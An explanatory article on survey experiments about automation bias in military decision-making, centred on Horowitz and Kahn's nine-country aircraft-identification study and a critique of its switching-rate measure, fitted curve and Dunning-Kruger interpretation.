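# Survey experiments on automation bias in national security decisions

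## What is automation bias, and how can a survey measure it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. It has become a military concern because armed forces now use decision-support systems, software that gives a person assessments or recommendations to accept or reject. Some of these systems nominate people or objects for attack, and an officer approves or rejects each nomination. That approval is a safeguard only if the officer would notice a bad one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

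Almost nobody outside the military can watch officers make this choice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as still limited, even though US commanders reportedly used such software heavily in the war against Iran. So researchers simulate parts of the decision by showing people a picture or a scenario, adding advice, and recording how it affects their answers.

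### The origin of the term

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied human judgment in cockpits where computers did much of the navigating and fault-finding. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they relied on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. The paper distinguished two errors that can result. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is failing to act because the automated system gave no alert, as when a pilot misses a real fire because no warning sounded.

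*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, includes an experiment that produced many errors of both kinds. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

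Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. But they did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. Relying on the aid was a good policy most of the time, but the students lacked calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong.

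People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an algorithm's recommendation despite good evidence for following it. A student who always ignored the monitoring aid would have made no commission errors but would probably have scored worse overall.

### First answer, advice, final answer

A survey experiment is a questionnaire that randomly gives respondents different versions of a scenario, so that researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the version. Another aviation study shows why the random assignment matters. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airline-style "glass cockpit" aircraft fly simulated flights and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful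 to begin with, and no analysis after the fact can rule that out.

In much of the security research, each participant answers the same question twice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used this design in a nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, and Kahn and colleagues repeated it with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In each round, the participant first identifies an aircraft as friendly or enemy. The participant then sees an identification from a decision aid, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomise whether this advice is right. Finally, the participant sees a reminder of the first answer and either confirms or changes it. The main outcome in both studies is the switching rate, the share of rounds in which a participant changes the first answer after seeing advice.

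The first answer is there to separate influence from coincidence. If participants saw the advice straight away, an answer that matched it might reflect the advice or might be what they would have said anyway. (An officer reviewing a machine-nominated target normally sees the nomination first, so this step has no obvious counterpart in the job.)

The design does not directly measure how often people change their minds unprompted. In the control rounds, participants received no advice, but they also had no chance to give a second answer. The rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer offer a rough substitute. Because there were only two options, anyone who switched in those rounds went against both the advice and their own first answer, which suggests second thoughts or inattention.

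The design also does not measure omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody could correct an answer without first receiving advice. We can learn little about omission errors from evidence about commission errors. In a second experiment, Skitka taught some participants explicitly about both kinds of error. They averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but omission errors did not change. To measure both kinds, an experiment needs a group that works without any aid. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included such a group, and found that participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no software.

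### The four outcomes

When advice contradicts the first answer, it can be right or wrong, and the participant can follow it or reject it.

| | Participant follows the advice | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use: the switch repairs a mistake | Rejection of correct advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error: the switch creates a mistake | Correct rejection |

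Kahn and colleagues code every commission error as "automation bias" and every rejection of correct advice as "algorithm aversion", but the behaviour alone doesn't establish either. Someone who rejects correct advice may distrust the algorithm or may just feel sure of their first answer, and the researchers concede that their design cannot tell these apart. Someone who follows wrong advice has not necessarily relied on the aid too much, because even a sensible user of an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

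The early definitions dealt with this by counting the failure to check as part of the error. Skitka defined a commission error as following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. Kahn and colleagues come closer to that standard by counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

### A worked example

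A made-up example shows what a switching rate can miss. Suppose a group plays 100 rounds of a task with two options. Its first answers are right in 60 rounds, and the advice is right half the time, whether the first answer was right or wrong.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right (60 rounds)** | 30 rounds, advice agrees | 30 rounds, advice contradicts |
| **First answer wrong (40 rounds)** | 20 rounds, advice contradicts | 20 rounds, advice agrees |

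Advice can change an answer only in the 50 rounds where it contradicts the participant's first answer. In the 20 rounds at the bottom right, the participant and the aid are both wrong. The final answer matches the aid's mistake, but there is no evidence in the data that the aid caused the participant's error.

Now take two groups that face exactly these rounds and switch equally often.

| | Group A | Group B |
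|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (out of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Switches to wrong advice (out of 30) | 5 | 15 |
| Switching rate over all 100 rounds | 20% | 20% |
| Correct final answers | 70 | 50 |

The two groups have the same switching rate, but Group A used the advice to correct its own mistakes and finished ten rounds better than it started, while Group B finished ten rounds worse and made three times as many commission errors. A switching rate, whether high or low, therefore can't by itself distinguish automation bias from good judgment.

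The choice of denominator can also mislead. Group B's 15 commission errors are 15% of all its rounds, 30% of the rounds in which advice contradicted the first answer, and 50% of the rounds in which contradicting advice was wrong. All three percentages are correct, but comparing two studies means little unless both use the same denominator.

The word "warrants" in the definition of automation bias raises another complication. If the first answers stay the same but the advice is right 80% of the time, the advice contradicts the first answer in 44 rounds. It is right in 32 of these and wrong in 12. A participant who knows these odds and has no way to look again should switch every time, which gives 80 correct final answers instead of 60. This participant follows wrong advice at all 12 opportunities, so the commission error rate is 100% even though there is no automation bias.

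The general rule is short. Let *p* be the chance that the first answer is right and *q* the chance that the advice is right, and assume that the two are independent. When they conflict, the advice is right with probability

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)],

which is above one half exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. So a participant who cannot recheck the evidence should follow the aid if it is more accurate than they are, and otherwise ignore it. To show automation bias, then, researchers need more than a count of errors. They need to know how accurate the aid was, what participants had reason to believe about its accuracy, and whether the participants could have caught the mistake themselves.

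### Stated trust and shown reliance

Researchers also ask people what they think of AI. After the aircraft rounds, Kahn and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with seven statements, including that AI is "sinister" and that it is, on balance, more accurate than humans. The answers measure how much people say they trust AI, which may not match how much they rely on it, as measured by switching.

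Stated trust and behaviour did not match very well in Skitka's flying task. The monitoring aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time. The students who used it guessed about 82%, yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who thought the aid gave bad instructions more often did make fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's summary gives the opposite result, that those who thought the aid most reliable erred least, but this does not fit the sign in the report's own table.) Stated trust seems to give a rough idea of who is more suspicious than whom, but a poor idea of how often any of them will follow a bad recommendation.

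Conjoint experiments vary several attributes of an option at once to estimate how much each one matters. A researcher might vary a weapon system's accuracy, degree of human oversight and purpose, and ask officers which version they would trust. This is a good way to learn what officers say they want from a machine, but it does not test whether they would follow a wrong recommendation.

### Who takes part

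The participants in this research are members of the public, cadets, and serving officers or other security professionals. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, tasks, settings and times other than those studied. Here, it includes how well results from each group apply to people who approve strikes.

The public is the group least like the people who make national security decisions. Horowitz and Kahn defend using it because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they see no reason to expect ordinary adults to do this task differently. That is plausible for matching a wing shape to a guide, but less so for a judgment that draws on years of practice. Medicine offers some evidence of how much practice matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions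 they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A study of only the inexperienced readers would have found the right direction of the effect for experienced ones, but would have greatly overestimated its size.

West Point cadets are closer to real decision-makers because they have been through basic military training, receive some teaching on AI, and will become second lieutenants in the US Army. But they have not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues say that non-commissioned officers, officers of other services, and mid- and late-career officers still need testing, since age and experience could make them more or less prone to the bias. Serving officers come closest in rank and training. Even so, an officer who takes a survey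 may never have approved a strike, and nobody dies if an answer is wrong.

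## What did the nine-country experiment find?

In the best-known of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries in 2022. They circulated a preprint in June 2023 and published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. Participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with a moderate background in AI switched more often than those with very little or extensive background, though this alone does not show that they over-trusted it.

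### The sample and the predictions

The nine countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. YouGov ran the survey in the United States and Russia, and Delta Poll ran it in the other seven. They recruited 9,016 people, about 1,000 in each country. The samples represent all adults except in Russia and China, where they represent only urban adults. The average participant was 46 years old, and 52% were women.

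All nine governments had published a national AI strategy. Eight of the countries ranked in the top 20 of Stanford University's 2021 index of national AI activity. Russia ranked lower, but its government had publicly said it wanted to lead the field. The researchers also wanted a range of regions and political systems, and countries where pollsters could draw a reliable sample.

Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses before they ran the survey. Their main prediction was a curve. They expected people with the least background in AI to be averse to it, people with a middling background to rely on it too much, and people with the most to rely on it about as much as they should. They also made three simpler predictions:

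- People who trust AI in general will follow an AI's advice more.
- People will follow a decision aid more, whether AI or human, if they hear that it has had more testing and training.
- People who are confident that they can do the task themselves will follow advice less.

The first two of these rest on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trust here is an attitude a person forms through knowledge or shared experience. Confidence is an expectation based on outside assurances, such as test results, about something the person may not understand at all. The researchers made no predictions about the effects of task difficulty or time pressure because they thought earlier work had settled them.

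### The task

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which misidentifying aircraft led to three deaths. Failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification played a part in both.

The session began with five practice rounds, in which participants saw the whole aircraft, had no time limit and learned immediately whether they were right. They still averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. So the typical participant had barely learned the task before it became harder. This matters for interpreting the later results, because a person who is more or less guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer.

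Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. Participants now had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft, and something obscured part of it. In the easier rounds, they could still see enough to identify it. Kahn and colleagues explain in their account of the same task that one of the three features was completely hidden in the harder rounds, so participants couldn't check the advice by eye.

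The advice came as a short message from a supposed teammate. One example reads "A human analyst has identified the airplane as a friendly airplane", followed by a sentence about the analyst's training.

### Nine conditions

The researchers varied three things about the message: whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing and being trained", and whether the identification was right or wrong. Apart from the name of the source, the wording was the same for AI and human. These combinations made eight conditions. In the ninth, the control, participants read that their team could not reach them.

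The software chose a condition at random in each round, so every condition covers roughly 10,000 of the 90,160 rounds. The average participant received advice in about nine of their ten rounds. The advice was wrong in four or five of those rounds, and in about two of them the wrong advice came from an AI.

In this design, the description of the teammate was unrelated to its accuracy. The "extensively tested" AI was right half the time, and so was the one still in testing. Participants could not have known this from the messages, and a sensible person would probably have assumed that the extensively tested AI was more accurate.

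The overall switching rate of 23% is fairly high, because even someone who always followed the advice would switch in only about 50% of rounds. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of the first answers. If nearly all the switches came after a contradiction, participants switched in up to 46% of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

### The AI background index

To test for the curve, Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's involvement with AI using their AI background index, a three-part score from 0 to 1. Kahn and colleagues rebuilt the index for their study of cadets and print the questions behind it.

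**Knowledge** is the score on two quiz questions. For one, respondents pick out the correct statements about AI, for example that machine learning is a type of AI. For the other, they choose among lists of the types of AI. One list is supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, the standard division of machine learning, while others include decoys such as "signal learning".

**Familiarity** measures exposure to AI. The options range from having heard about AI in the news or from friends, through following AI news closely, to having extensive experience in AI research or development. The upper end of the scale therefore includes both people who follow AI news closely and people who report working on AI.

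**Experience** combines programming experience with the use of nine everyday applications, including translation sites, digital assistants, search engines and self-driving cars. Participants said whether they had used each one and whether, as far as they knew, it used AI.

Familiarity and experience each make up two fifths of the index, and knowledge makes up one fifth:

index = (knowledge + 2 × familiarity + 2 × experience) / 5

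The researchers gave knowledge less weight because the quiz was too hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both questions.

Someone who scores 0.5 on knowledge, 0.25 on familiarity and 0.3 on experience has an index of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 5, or 0.32. The scale goes up to 1, but 0.32 is just inside the top quarter of this sample, which had a median of 0.196 and a mean of 0.224. A "middling" background in this study therefore means about 0.2, which a person can reach without knowing much about AI.

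### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn first plotted the average switching rate in rounds with AI advice against the index. Switching rose from the lowest scores, peaked near the average score, and then fell and levelled out above about 0.31.

The researchers then fitted regressions, statistical models that estimate how one factor is related to another while holding other measured factors constant. The factors held constant included age, sex, education, political views, practice score and attitude to AI. The models predicted the following switching rates in rounds with AI advice.

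| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four measures show a rise and a fall, so the pattern does not depend on one part of the index, but the sizes differ. Familiarity has the largest rise, 10 percentage points, and people at the top of that scale still switch slightly more than people at the bottom. Knowledge has a rise of only three points and a much bigger fall.

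The location of the peak is less certain than the table suggests. For the index as a whole, with *x* as a person's score and *P* as the chance of switching, the preprint's model is

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² + other factors.

This expression peaks where *x* equals 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and more than three quarters of the participants scored below that. The plot of simple averages peaks at about 0.2, in the middle of the sample. Either peak could be called "moderate", but a score of 0.2 describes a typical member of the public, while 0.42 describes someone with clearly more exposure to AI than most.

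The equation predicts the 16% switching rate only at an index of 1, and nobody scored that high. The highest score was 0.86 according to the preprint's summary table, or 0.90 according to its text. At those scores, the equation predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. So the model supports a hump, with roughly equal switching at both ends, better than it supports the idea that the people who know most about AI switch least.

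The model uses 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, about two thirds. The rest seem to be missing mainly because participants gave no usable answer about their political views or their attitudes to AI. The attitude questions allowed "don't know", and the people who chose it are unlikely to be a random sample of the public. They may well be concentrated at the low end of the index, where the model estimates how averse to AI people are.

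### Difficulty, skill and described testing

Participants switched more often in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI and 4.1 when it came from a human. This fits the usual finding that people rely more on help when a task gets harder. But the harder rounds always came last, so some of the difference could be due to tiredness or a growing habit of accepting advice.

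Participants who did better in practice switched their answers less often. With AI advice, each additional correct practice answer was associated with a 1.1 percentage point drop in switching. Participants who got none of the five practice questions right switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with about 18% for those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants had just seen how well they were doing, but it is equally a measure of skill. Skilled participants make fewer mistakes and so have fewer to correct, and the preprint's analysis does not separate this effect from greater confidence in their own judgment.

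The one exception was advice from a well-tested human analyst, after which participants switched about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

Describing the teammate as having had "extensive testing and training" had a real but small effect, raising switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. Women switched about 3.5 points more often than men, if the regression codes sex in the same way as the summary table. Together, the factors in the preprint's main models explain 2% or less of the variation in switching from one round to the next.

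How the AI was described mattered most to participants who could do the task. Those with a perfect practice score switched their answers in about 20% of rounds when the AI was described as well tested, and in 16% when it was described as still in testing. The description made hardly any difference to those with low practice scores. This is reasonable, because participants who can tell the aircraft apart have more to lose by taking bad advice, and so more reason to consider how good the adviser is.

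### Did people prefer the AI to the human?

On simple averages, participants switched answers more for the human teammate when the teammate was well tested, but more for the AI when it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards, and may see even a half-trained algorithm as better than a half-trained analyst, who is prone to ordinary human error.

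One of the preprint's regressions appears to show that AI advice raised switching by 4.5 percentage points, but this is probably an artefact. The regression uses all 90,160 rounds, including about 10,000 control rounds in which nobody could switch, and it puts those control rounds in the same comparison group as the rounds with human advice.

If AI advice and human advice had both led to switching in exactly 23% of rounds, adding 10,002 control rounds with no switches to the 40,255 human-advice rounds would have lowered that group's average to about 18%. AI advice would then seem to add between four and five points, even though the source of the advice made no difference. The 4.5-point estimate is therefore poor evidence that participants favoured machines. The simple averages are a better guide because they leave out the control rounds.

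### Trust in AI

Participants gave mixed responses to the seven statements about AI. Most agreed that it has many beneficial applications (73%) and that it is exciting (62%), but 43% thought it was dangerous and 36% thought it was sinister. On accuracy, 46% agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans.

Horowitz and Kahn combined the answers into a trust score and plotted it against switching. When an AI advised them, people with the lowest trust switched least, and the rate rose unevenly as trust increased. How thoroughly the AI was said to have been tested made little difference to people with below-average trust, but those with above-average trust were noticeably more likely to follow the well-tested AI than the one still in testing. The researchers conclude that test results matter only once a person is open to the technology, and they count the prediction about trust as confirmed.

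The experiment offers only weak evidence that general trust in AI leads to more reliance on it. In the paper's regressions, which hold other factors constant, the estimate for "AI sentiment" is negative in all four models that include it, though statistically significant at the 5% level in only one. If the variable runs in the same direction as the trust score, people who felt better about AI were, if anything, slightly less likely to change their answers on its advice. One possible reason the regressions conflict with a simple plot of trust is that people with more AI background also tend to trust AI more. The plot may partly show the effect of background, which the regressions remove.

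### Differences between countries

The preprint does not compare the nine countries with each other. Horowitz and Kahn used "country fixed effects", which give each country its own baseline switching rate in the model. If, say, Swedes switch less than Americans for reasons unrelated to AI background, the fixed effects stop that difference from distorting the curve.

The adjustment makes the pooled result more believable, but it doesn't show whether the curve appears in every country. The model fits a single curve to all the participants together, so a strong hump in five countries and none in the other four could produce much the same result. The experiment therefore found the pattern in the combined sample, but did not establish it in each of the nine countries.

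### The Dunning-Kruger explanation

The researchers explain the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little ability in an area to overestimate themselves. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in 1999. Horowitz and Kahn draw in particular on later work by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning on the "beginner's bubble", in which people become overconfident after learning a little, then less overconfident as they learn more.

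Applied to AI, the argument is that people who know nothing about a technology tend to fear and reject it, so they ignore its advice even when they should take it. People who know a little would think they understand AI but not know enough to recognise where it fails, so they would accept too much of its advice. People who know a lot would have seen both its uses and its failures, and could tell when an output needs checking. The preprint's example of such a failure is a language model that invents an article and attributes it to a real author. Someone who has never come across this may copy the reference without looking it up.

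In both the preprint and the abstract of the published article, the researchers describe people with the least experience as only "slightly" more likely to be averse to algorithms.

For the last step, there is some evidence about accuracy as well as switching. It comes from participants who scored below 60% in practice, in rounds where they switched their answer to match an algorithm's advice. A switch scored 100 if it corrected a mistake and 0 if it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The average rose from about 50 among people with little AI background to nearly 70 among those with the most. People with more background therefore seem to have switched at better moments, which is consistent with calibrated reliance. However, the measure excludes everyone who kept their first answer, so it cannot show whether the same people also rejected good advice. Few participants scored near the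 top of the AI background index, and even fewer would have also had a poor practice score.

The explanation's middle step, that people with a moderate background overestimate how well they understand AI, has no direct evidence. The researchers tested what participants knew but did not measure how much they thought they knew, and the study's "self-confidence" measure is about recognising aircraft. The overconfidence is therefore an inference from the shape of the curve, which other explanations could also produce.

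Later evidence also suggests that people who know more about AI may not judge better when they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people used AI to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared, and people with higher AI literacy were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. The task differed from deciding whether to accept a single recommendation, and participants rated themselves rather than the AI, but the results are a reason not to assume that overconfidence fades as people learn more about AI.

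## Does the curve show that moderate familiarity causes over-trust?

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers somewhat more often after an AI advised them. Horowitz and Kahn interpret their curve as a sign that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The extra switches would be over-trust only if they were mistakes. The Dunning-Kruger explanation also requires that switching fall again among people who know more, and that familiarity itself cause the change. All three conditions are uncertain, and studies of AI literacy with other tasks have found different patterns.

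### Were the extra switches mistakes?

The switching rate counts both good and bad changes of mind, so a higher rate doesn't by itself show too much trust. In a review of research on trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Switching is trusting behaviour, and people can follow advice they don't particularly trust because they have nothing better to go on.

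Many participants were in that position, since the average practice score of 53% was barely better than guessing. Suppose someone with that accuracy reads that an AI has had "extensive testing and training" and assumes it is right 80% of the time. Expecting the AI to be more accurate, they should switch whenever it contradicts them, which in this experiment would mean switching in about half of all rounds. The actual switching rate was 23%. The 80% is hypothetical, but any assumed accuracy above 53% leads to the same choice. By this standard, the typical participant relied on the advice too little.

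The advice was right only half the time, but following it would barely have lowered the typical participant's accuracy. If people were as accurate in the test rounds as in practice, always following the advice would have given them 50% correct answers and never following it 53%. For participants who got four out of five right in practice, always following it would have lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%. Over-trust could do substantial harm to accuracy mainly among these skilled participants, and they switched less than the others.

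Horowitz and Kahn did find that, among participants with low practice scores, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, that share also depends on how often people's first answers were wrong. If someone switched every time they were contradicted, and their first answers were right only 30% of the time, 70% of their switches would be corrections. Accuracy that far below guessing is unlikely with two options, so some of the rise probably reflects better judgment. The preprint doesn't give the first-answer accuracy needed to tell how much.

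Taken at face value, the rise is also a problem for the claim about people in the middle. If the share of good switches climbs steadily with AI background, people with a moderate background switch more often than novices and a larger share of their switches are good. The table below combines the switching rates from the preprint's model with these accuracy figures. It assumes 60% accuracy in the middle, halfway between the two ends.

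| | Little AI background | Moderate | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| Share of switches that correct a mistake | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Rounds in which a switch corrects a mistake | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| Rounds in which a switch creates a mistake | 10% | 10% | 6% |

On these numbers, people with a moderate AI background make as many commission errors as novices do, and all of their extra switches are useful corrections. This is only an illustration, because it applies accuracy figures for low scorers to switching rates for everyone. But it shows that switching can peak at a moderate background without over-reliance peaking there too. Plotting commission errors alone against the AI background index would test the claim directly, but the preprint doesn't do this.

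The lower switching rate among people with the most AI background is ambiguous too. Kokje's *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that delaying an AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Similarly, AI experts who switch less may be better at spotting bad advice, or they may just be less willing to take any advice.

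### Does switching fall again among people who know more?

The fitted curve peaks at an index of about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the curve only rises for most of the sample.

The curve is also very flat around its peak. Horowitz and Kahn report a predicted switching rate of 20% at a score of zero. From that baseline, their coefficients imply the following rates at other scores.

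| AI background index | Predicted switching rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 0.20 | 23.3% |
| 0.31 | 24.3% |
| 0.42 (peak) | 24.6% |
| 0.60 | 23.7% |
| 0.86 (highest score in the summary table) | 19.4% |

The model predicts less switching than for a typical participant, at 0.20, only for people who score above 0.63, which is more than two and a half standard deviations above the mean. The preprint doesn't report how many people scored that high. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, about one person in ten would score above 0.42 and fewer than one in 200 above 0.63. The real scores have a longer upper tail, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher, but the evidence for a fall in switching still comes from a small part of the sample.

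Horowitz and Kahn tested for a curve by including the square of the index in their model, and its coefficient was negative and statistically significant. This is good evidence that switching does not keep rising at the same rate, but weaker evidence that it falls, because a parabola fitted to data that rise and then level off will still show a peak and a decline.

For example, suppose switching rises at first and then stays at exactly 24%, with equal numbers of people at each score.

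| Score | True switching rate | Best-fitting parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18.2% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 21.7% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 23.8% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 24.5% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 23.8% |

The parabola peaks near 0.6 and then falls, even though no one in the example becomes less likely to switch. With enough participants, the squared term would be highly significant.

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed the two-lines test in 2018 to deal with this problem. It fits one straight line to the lower scores and another to the higher scores. Researchers can claim a hump only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and both slopes are statistically significant. In the made-up example, the second line would be flat and the claim would fail.

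The preprint reports no test of this kind, and the aircraft data might not pass one even if the hump is real. With a break at 0.42, the second line would be fitted to about 2,600 rounds, roughly a tenth of the 26,214 in the model. The predicted fall between 0.42 and 0.60 is only about one percentage point, and the standard error of a 24% switching rate over that many rounds is about 0.8 points, before allowing for each person contributing several rounds.

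The plot of simple averages gives better support for a real decline, because switching peaks near the average score and starts falling where there are still plenty of participants. But between roughly 0.2 and 0.42, the simple averages fall while the regression's fitted curve rises. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference to the control variables, the country fixed effects and the clustering of standard errors. Clustering can't be a reason, because it changes the estimated uncertainty but not the curve. The loss of a third of the rounds and the use of a parabola are more plausible causes. It therefore isn't clear whether a person who scores 0.35 is past the peak or still approaching it.

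For familiarity on its own, the peak comes even later, at about 0.55, judging by the model's starting slope and its predicted rates at the two ends of the scale. The preprint doesn't give the average familiarity score, but Kahn and colleagues later studied 702 young, university-educated people from the same survey, whose average was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the whole sample was similar, the people most inclined to switch were "moderately" familiar with AI by the scale's standard but much more familiar with it than most people.

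### Is familiarity the cause?

The researchers randomly assigned the advice, but they could only measure people's background in AI. Anything correlated with that background could therefore produce the curve.

The regressions control for some of the obvious alternative explanations, including age and education. With other factors held constant, age made almost no difference to switching after AI advice, and more educated participants switched slightly more. But the model assumes that each of these effects is linear. If people in the middle of the age range switched most and also tended to have middling AI scores, part of the age effect would appear as an effect of AI background.

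Inattention could explain the low switching at the bottom of the index. Someone who rushes through the survey will probably do badly on the quiz and report little experience with AI. They may also confirm their first answer in every round because that takes the least effort. They would then look averse to algorithms without having any opinion about them.

The preprint describes no attention check, and other research suggests that one would have been useful. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 234 students a test of AI knowledge and, later, an attention check that told them to answer "married" whatever their marital status. The failure rate was 41.9%, and failing was weakly correlated with AI test scores (0.13), although the study's main result held with or without the students who failed.

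The curve may also appear because people with a middling AI background take advice more readily, whoever gives it. The experiment could test this, because participants also received advice from a human analyst in 40,255 rounds. If the same people switched most in those rounds too, the curve would have little to do with AI. However, Horowitz and Kahn report the curve only for AI advice.

If over-trust explained the curve, people who trusted AI more should have switched more on its advice. If anything, the regressions suggest the opposite. In the main background model, the coefficient for "AI sentiment" is −0.274 (standard error 0.161). The simple plot of trust looks different, which may be because trust overlaps with AI background. The preprint also doesn't say whether a high score means a positive attitude to AI, so the coefficient may have the reverse meaning. The relationship may also be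 curved, which a straight-line model would miss.

If the coding is straightforward, though, trust in AI did not increase switching among people with the same background, so over-trust would be unlikely to explain the hump. Kahn and colleagues also found no clear relationship between attitudes to AI and following wrong AI advice (coefficient 0.071, standard error 0.116).

The Dunning-Kruger effect is itself disputed. The classic studies sorted people by their test scores and found that the lowest scorers overestimated themselves most. In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that much of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Very low scores partly reflect bad luck that doesn't affect people's estimates of their own ability, so the lowest scorers will seem to overestimate themselves even if they have no special lack of insight. People also tend to rate themselves above average, which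 adds to the apparent overestimation. Kruger and Dunning replied that the pattern remained after they corrected for unreliable tests. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski analysed intelligence data with methods meant to avoid the artefact and found little sign of the effect.

This criticism doesn't apply directly to the aircraft experiment, because its participants never rated their own understanding of AI. The problem there is that the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is about overestimating yourself, doesn't by itself explain automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine. People who overestimate how well they understand AI might think it more accurate than it is, but they might just as easily be too sure that it is useless. To test the explanation, researchers could randomly give people no lesson, a short lesson or a long lesson about AI, ask how well they think they understand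 it, and then count how often they follow an AI's wrong advice.

### Do other studies find the same curve?

Other studies have linked knowledge of AI to how people respond to it, but the direction varies. *Adopting AI* (2023), by a team that included Horowitz and Kahn, used surveys of American adults from 2018 and 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People with more familiarity and expertise were more likely to support every application except weapons. The surveys measured support for a technology, not whether people follow its advice, but they are a reason to doubt that attitudes to civilian AI carry over to military AI.

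Tully and colleagues found mostly the opposite relationship. Across seven studies, people with lower AI literacy were typically more open to using AI. People did not expect this. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

In a study of 401 people, those who did worse on a 17-question AI test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. The AI background index in the aircraft experiment adds knowledge and use together, as though both measured the same thing. If one is sometimes high when the other is low, a middling score could belong to a heavy user who knows little about AI or to a well-informed person who rarely uses it, and these people might respond to advice quite differently.

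In another study, of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy thought AI was less capable and feared it more, yet were more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues explain this by saying that people who don't know how AI works are more likely to find it magical, and feel awe, when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as humour or emotion. On this explanation, they are drawn to AI without overestimating its abilities, whereas the Dunning-Kruger explanation of the aircraft results depends on people failing to see AI's limits.

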